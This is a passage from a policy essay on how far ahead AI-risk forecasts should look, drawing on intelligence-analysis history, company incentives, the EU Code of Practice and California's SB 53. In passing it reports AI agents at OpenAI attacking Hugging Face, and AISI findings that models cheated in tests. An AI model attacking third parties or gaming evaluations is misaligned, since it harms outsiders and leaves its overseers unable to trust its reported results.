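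Even so, events seriously tested every publication within two years, whether it looked ahead eight months or 19 years, so its publisher needed to revisit it within that time. Even a ten-year forecast can have a new edition every six months. Global Trends appeared about every four years, and nearly three years passed between the two sets of British scenarios, and these long gaps were a greater weakness than how far ahead the publications looked.

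### When a shorter horizon works better

Suppose a task horizon doubles every four to eight months, but nobody knows the exact rate. In six months it will grow by a factor of between 1.7 and 2.8, which is precise enough to plan the safeguards for a new model. In two years it will grow by a factor of between 8 and 64, and in five years by a factor of between about 180 and 33,000, which is too wide a range for planning.

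Short-range forecasts that are revised often are better for quick decisions. A company that chooses the wrong safeguards for its next model can correct them in the following release. US officials can likewise change the three-day deadline for dealing with serious flaws when attackers get faster. LEAP's April 2026 error did little harm to anyone who planned one month at a time.

The five-year range looks less discouraging when restated as the time until AI reaches a given level. Growth from two hours to 64 hours takes five doublings, or between 20 and 40 months. A power company that needs five years to replace its control systems will be late in either case, so it only has to judge whether a model of that ability would endanger the old equipment. A law that takes 24 months would be in time for the slow date but too late for the fast one, so more precise forecasting is worth funding there.

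Forecasting only a short way ahead does harm when it leaves out risks that take longer to prepare for. Suppose a government publishes a perfect two-year forecast every year, and attacks on old water-company controls will become common in 2032. The first warning appears in 2030. If replacing the controls takes five years, the new ones are ready in 2035, after three years of attacks. Every forecast was correct, and revising them monthly would not have helped. A rough estimate in 2027 that put the risk at 40% by 2032 would have been more useful to the water company because it left time to replace the controls, even though its Brier score would be 0.36 and the two-year forecasts would score a perfect 0.

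### Whether to stop forecasting far ahead

The case for giving up long-range forecasts is stronger than the people who write them tend to admit. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so a government could not use accuracy over three years to decide whose 30-year forecasts to trust. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did little to change the views of either the specialists or the superforecasters. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* concludes from the tournament's early results that its long-range forecasts are more like opinion polls.

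However, a government that stops making long-range forecasts still makes long-range decisions. The EU budget that assumed human-like AI around 2050 relied on a bad forecast. A government that spends nothing on new hospital computers is also making an assumption about the attacks of the 2030s. Stating such assumptions as explicit estimates at least lets people challenge them.

Forecasters can also report how uncertain they are. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked 11 forecasters and policy experts how likely it was that a government-led project would build the first AI of a certain advanced level, assuming that AI was built in the United States by 2035. The average answer was 34%, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. That range is very wide, but it still gives officials reason to plan for both outcomes.

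The record supports three changes to forecasting. Forecasters should start with the existing trend and explain any departure from it. The LEAP experts would then have had to defend the slowdown implied by their 2030 date. Forecasters should also give ranges of dates, because a single year encourages false confidence and makes headlines when it is revised. Finally, they should pair long-range forecasts with questions that will be answered within a year or two. For example, someone who expects AI-assisted attacks on water companies by 2032 could also predict what share of simulated industrial networks the best models will break into next year.

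Those shorter questions can test a particular step in an argument about 2032, though given the tournament's results, they can't show whose forecast to trust. If models still fail on industrial networks in 2028, the forecaster has to change the predicted date or find a different reason for it.

Forecasters also need time for long-range questions when more urgent work arrives. The British government runs an internal forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, where civil servants, intelligence staff and academics make anonymous forecasts and debate them. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* says its purpose is to improve intelligence analysis, especially long-range forecasts on subjects that get less attention during a crisis. Such a tournament could include a standing set of questions about AI in 2028, 2030 and 2035, and participants could revise their answers whenever AISI finished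 a new round of tests.

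## Why organisations favour the short or the long view

Deadlines, customers, critics and competitors usually influence how far ahead organisations forecast more than accuracy does. American intelligence officers have complained for decades that these pressures leave too few people working on distant threats. They were writing about wars and terrorism, but government analysts and AI companies face several of the same pressures.

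### How urgent work crowds out long-range work

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who later worked for the CIA, published *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* in 1949. In *Analysis and Policy*, Jack Davis (1992) calls it probably the most influential book on American intelligence analysis. According to Heidenrich (2007), in *The State of Strategic Intelligence*, Kent feared that analysts who worked closely with policymakers would lose their objectivity, and he thought this a greater danger than isolation. During the Cold War, CIA analysts had little daily contact with the officials who read their work, so many had time to study a subject in depth.

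Analysts later spent less time on long-term work. Heidenrich cites a survey of several hundred analysts in which one said that such work had fallen from 60% of their time about 15 years earlier to only 20% to 25%. One person's recollection is weak evidence, and some supervisors thought that analysts were doing more strategic work than people reported. But Jack Davis (2003), who had worked for the CIA since 1956, describes the same shift. He thought the staff cuts of the 1990s fell much harder on strategic and in-depth work than on current reporting. After 11 September 2001, intelligence leaders moved even more analysts to tactical work.

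The shift is hard to reverse because analysts lose the skills. Heidenrich quotes a former head of the State Department's intelligence bureau as saying that most analysts no longer knew how to do strategic work. A manager who wants a ten-year estimate may then have nobody who can write it, which is another reason to ask for a daily report instead.

There are no comparable figures for AI forecasting. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both dropped forecasting plans from later versions of their frameworks, which fits the pattern, but they may have just found such forecasts unhelpful.

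### How warnings fail

In *Warning Intelligence*, Cynthia Grabo, a warning analyst for the US Defense Department for 30 years, found that agencies in many crises had plenty of information but did not assess it properly. She thought poor analysis caused more failures than missing information did. Most crises give early signs weeks, months or years ahead. Someone who remembers those signs and connects them with current reports will usually understand the situation better than a duty officer who has seen only the latest news. OpenAI had a similar problem with the early signs it saw before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

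American analysts made a different kind of mistake before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. In the year before the invasion, they repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon. *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002) explains that they assumed Iraq would need several years to recover from its long war with Iran. So many analysts shared this assumption that they rarely examined it, and they did not recognise how heavily their conclusion depended on it. More reports of Iraqi troop movements might not have helped, because analysts could have explained the movements as a bluff.

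Doug MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analysis directorate from 1993 to 1995, responded with a method later called linchpin analysis. Analysts name the few assumptions a conclusion depends on, the events that could overturn them, and the early signs of those events. The NCSC judged in May 2025 that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely, and the linchpin of that judgement was the belief that skilled people would have to stay involved. The first model to complete a long attack on a simulated network by itself would have been a good early warning. AISI reported this in spring 2026, but the NCSC published no revised judgement before the attack on Hugging Face in July.

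Governments may fail to act on a warning even when it is correct. Davis believes, from the public record, that before 11 September 2001 intelligence agencies clearly warned of a growing danger of a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States, and that many of the responsible officials believed them. The government still did not take adequate protective measures. Some observers call such a warning "inconvenient", because acting on it would have meant spending money, annoying interest groups and disrupting established ways of working.

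### What each kind of work misses

Tactical analysts can learn quickly from their mistakes, but those who search for known kinds of harm may miss new ones. For example, a team that looks for criminals among a company's customers will not find an AI agent that attacks someone during an internal test, because no customer is involved.

Strategic analysts can ask whether the company is looking in the right place. Grabo points out that without strategic warning, an agency may not collect intelligence on the threat, and may then ignore or misread a tactical warning. She thought American forces could have avoided the disaster at Pearl Harbor in 1941 if they had fully used their available reconnaissance to search for the Japanese fleet.

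Preparation can also matter more than knowing the date. Davis cites the argument that a well-prepared government with no warning of a specific attack can limit the damage better than an unprepared one with warning. For example, a hospital with tested offline copies of its records can recover from an attack it did not expect, while a few days' warning would be little help to a hospital without them.

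Strategic work in turn depends on detailed reporting. During the Second World War, a research branch of the American intelligence service studied foreign ports, railways and other infrastructure, mostly from public sources. Heidenrich describes how its economists in London used this information to choose bombing targets. They identified oil production as the weak point of the German war effort, and bombing it caused a fuel shortage that grounded most of the German air force. Commanders could not have worked out which targets mattered most from the detailed studies alone, but the economists would have had only a theory without them.

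Without tactical work, forecasters also cannot show that a long-range danger from AI misuse is getting closer. Suppose a ministry expects AI-assisted attacks on hospitals to become common in the early 2030s. It can use reports of attempted attacks to decide whether to speed up its plans, and a few failed attempts in 2028 might be the best evidence it gets. If nobody collects these reports, the forecast looks equally speculative every year, which makes it easier to cut the forecasting team's budget or to close the team, as the US did with its Strategic Futures Group.

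### Pressures on governments

Davis writes that intelligence analysts risk blame for failing to warn if they are cautious, and criticism for "crying wolf" if they are bold. Successful warnings bring little credit, because neither the CIA's analysis directorate nor its critics kept a scorecard of them. Grabo gives the underlying reason: "A non-event attracts no attention."

Experts can disagree about which warnings failed. Davis lists the Communist attacks on South Korea in 1950 among the major failures to warn, but *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites research that counts the Korean War among cases where agencies warned clearly and leaders, who were pursuing other policies, did not heed them. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) argues against sorting warnings into simple successes and failures. That makes sense for historians, but it also means a forecasting unit will struggle to prove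 its worth to a finance ministry.

Analysts probably keep long-range forecasts vague to avoid blame. They can look foolish if they give a 60% chance of a specific harm by 2029, so it is safer to say that AI will matter more "in the coming years", which cannot be proved wrong. The AI sections of the US threat assessments fit this explanation but don't prove it.

Elections probably shorten horizons too. Suppose a minister spends £300 million on new hospital computers, and they prevent a serious attack six years later. Opponents can criticise the spending at the next election, while the benefit, an attack that never happens, comes under a successor. This argument rests on incentives, and there appears to be no public evidence that an election has shortened a government's AI forecasts. Elections can also create demand for a long view, as new administrations did for Global Trends.

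Secrecy can narrow the evidence analysts use as well as delay its publication. Heidenrich complains that most intelligence analysts use mainly secret information and neglect libraries, trade journals and other open sources, partly because daily deadlines leave no time for them. Such an analyst could miss much of what matters about AI, such as published test results or the price of computing power.

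Governments also depend on companies for access to unreleased models. This improves short-range forecasts most, because a tester who receives a model weeks before its release learns about that model, not about its successor two years later. An institute might hesitate to publish unwelcome findings if it fears losing access. There is no public evidence that AISI has done so, and it has published unflattering results about leading companies' models, including their cheating in its tests and weaknesses in their safeguards.

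### Why companies might exaggerate or play down what is coming

When a company releases a model, it must decide which safeguards the model needs. Test results help with that decision, but a forecast for 2030 usually does not, so staff have a strong reason to finish the tests first. The companies' frameworks tie much of their testing to releases. We can only infer that this testing takes staff time away from longer forecasts, because none of the three companies publishes how it divides its staff between testing and forecasting.

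A company can benefit from saying that very powerful AI is close. The claim may attract investors and staff, and governments may listen more carefully to a company that seems to be building something important. It may also strengthen the case for rules that only large companies can afford to follow. But the same claim can bring stricter regulation, alarm customers and reveal to competitors which methods are working. A company that admits its next model will be dangerous may also have to delay it.

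These motives are plausible, but showing that they changed a particular forecast is much harder. For example, the suspicion that companies would hold back high hacking scores in 2025 predicted the published results poorly. Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 was less specific about the company's acceleration than the private version was. The company may have wanted to avoid alarm, or it may have wanted to keep the sentence short.

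A company's statement tends to be more credible when the company gives something up by making it. When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in cyber, it also paused some work and restricted access to the model's full hacking abilities. This makes the classification more credible than a prediction in an interview, although it may also have made the product look impressive.

Liability can also push in both directions. California's new AI law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so lawyers may advise a company to say as little as possible about the future. But a company that sells shares can be held liable for leaving out an important risk. Anthropic announced in a share prospectus that it had met its research-speed threshold. Fear of liability may have contributed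 to that disclosure, though the company has not said so.

### Rules that set a horizon or a rhythm

The European Union has gone furthest in asking companies for dates. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers developers whose models could cause large-scale harm. These developers divide each major risk into tiers, similar to capability thresholds. Their safety frameworks must then include estimates of when they "reasonably foresee" having a model above the highest tier they have already reached. The estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", and developers must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

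METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer could forecast when its models will reach a risk tier. One cyber tier begins when a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. Suppose a developer's best model has a 50% task horizon of two hours. That horizon would have to double twice to reach the tier, which would take 8 to 16 months if each doubling took four to eight months. The developer could publish that range and say that it assumes steady growth. Under METR's template, a company whose model has already reached the biological tier must define a higher one. If the same applies to cyber, OpenAI would need a tier above Critical now that Astra has reached that level.

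The Code also requires each company to review its framework at least every 12 months and to consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12. The company must do this sooner if it has reason to think the framework will become inadequate. Twelve months is a short horizon for a law but a long one compared with most of the companies' own assessments.

The Code is voluntary, although the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counts 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company may withdraw its signature at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, but it would still have to comply with the Act in another way.

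There is little public evidence that companies have produced the estimates. The published frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind give no such dates. The companies may have given estimates to the EU's AI Office, which must receive an unredacted copy of each framework within five business days of its confirmation. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that in March 2026, eight months after the Code appeared, a taskforce of signatories discussed how to make such forecasts, including by combining several companies' estimates. This suggests that the method was still unsettled.

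If the estimates were published, hospitals and power companies could plan around them. AI companies will object that people would treat an uncertain date as a promise. The Code already partly addresses this objection by stating that information about future developments is "subject to change". The AI Office could also publish a combined range without naming companies.

California's law, SB 53, sets a reporting schedule but no forecast horizon. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2025). The developer specifies the other schedule, so the interval could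 be longer than three months.

Under California's SB-53, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, according to a summary by BillTrack50. They must also review their safety frameworks once a year and publish changes within 30 days, as AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains.

The attack on Hugging Face showed that the focus on internal use is valuable. But OpenAI had only about two months of warning in that case, so a summary every three months could easily have come too late. The law also doesn't require any estimate of what the next models will do.

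Outsiders cannot easily check whether companies comply. Under California's *SB 53*, developers submit the summaries confidentially, and the state's public-records law does not cover incident reports. There appears to be no public evidence of how many summaries the office that receives them has received or what it did with them. The office could publish how many arrived and how many were late without revealing anything sensitive. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an April 2026 article on the legal news site Mondaq, so there is no record of compliance with its main duties yet.

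### Evaluators inside companies

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can see unreleased models and internal incidents, and they can follow small signs over months, as Grabo recommended. METR needed this kind of access to estimate Anthropic's acceleration.

Evaluators who spend months in a company may, however, come to share its assumptions, or avoid criticism so that the company invites them back. Kent had the same fear about analysts who work closely with policymakers. Davis, who wanted the two groups to work more closely together, replied that separating them to protect analysts' integrity makes the analysts irrelevant. He cited a 1996 commission that found that officials ignoring analysis was a bigger problem than officials distorting it.

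Davis's reply is only partly convincing here, because an AI company has a product to sell. A government or an independent fund could choose and pay the evaluators, and move them to another company after a year. The evaluators would also need the right to publish their conclusions without the company's approval.

Companies will still want to keep their research methods secret, as Anthropic's redactions showed. A contract could bar the company from redacting a few items, such as the evaluators' estimate of when it will reach its next threshold and their confidence in that estimate. Readers could then check the forecast later, even though they could not check the reasoning behind it.

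Evaluators in one company also see only part of the danger. Suppose three developers have a 30%, a 30% and a 20% chance of reaching a dangerous level within a year. If these chances were independent, the probability that at least one developer would reach it is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8), or about 61%. But the developers use similar methods and chips, so they are likely to succeed or fail together, and the true figure probably lies between 30% and 61%. A government needs this combined figure, which is higher than any one company's estimate. The EU's Code lets developers use forecasts made jointly with other companies, and embedded evaluators could help to produce a joint forecast. They would still learn little about developers that refuse to take part.

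### A government unit with a protected long-range remit

Embedded evaluators would mostly improve forecasts of the next few models. To forecast further ahead, a government could set up a unit that other departments cannot divert to urgent work. Grabo thought it desirable to free some analysts from constant demands for current reports. She had worked with such a group, the full-time research staff that served the Watch Committee for most of its 25 years and worked only on warning. American agencies set up the committee after North Korea attacked the South in 1950. It met at least weekly and reported to the highest intelligence authorities.

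The committee shows that a government can protect such work for a long time, though the committee watched for military attacks rather than changes decades away. That protection ended in 1975, when the agencies discontinued the committee and substantially reduced its research staff.

Davis preferred to leave most strategic warning to ordinary analytic units, where analysts have better contacts, data and knowledge of their subjects. A separate AI unit could lose touch with current models within months. But Davis admitted that when units do both current and deeper analysis, the current work tends to crowd out the deeper work. He wanted specialised offices to produce independent warnings and host ordinary analysts temporarily. An AI unit could therefore combine a small permanent staff with people seconded from AISI or the NCSC for six months at a time.

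Officials may also ignore a unit that chooses its own topics. Davis proposed involving them from the start in choosing topics and the early-warning indicators to monitor. His rough and perhaps romanticised model was Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, where policy officials and intelligence staff write assessments together. Involving officials would make warnings harder to dismiss, but they might avoid topics that could embarrass them. A sensible compromise would let officials choose most of the topics and the unit choose a few.

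Legal protection would help forecasts survive, but only to some extent. Congress requires the US Annual Threat Assessment, which survived the cuts of 2025, while Global Trends did not. But the Assessment contains few testable claims about AI. A law should therefore require a forecast and specify its contents, for example probabilities for dated events two, five and ten years ahead, with a public update every six months. A hostile government could still appoint weak staff or repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly.

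The unit could justify its cost even if it were rarely right. Suppose it costs £4 million a year, or £20 million over five years, and that an early start on replacing old control systems would avoid £500 million of damage. The unit would pay for itself if it raised the chance of that early start by four percentage points. Nobody could measure such a small change afterwards, so the unit would remain vulnerable to cuts whenever a minister needed to save money.
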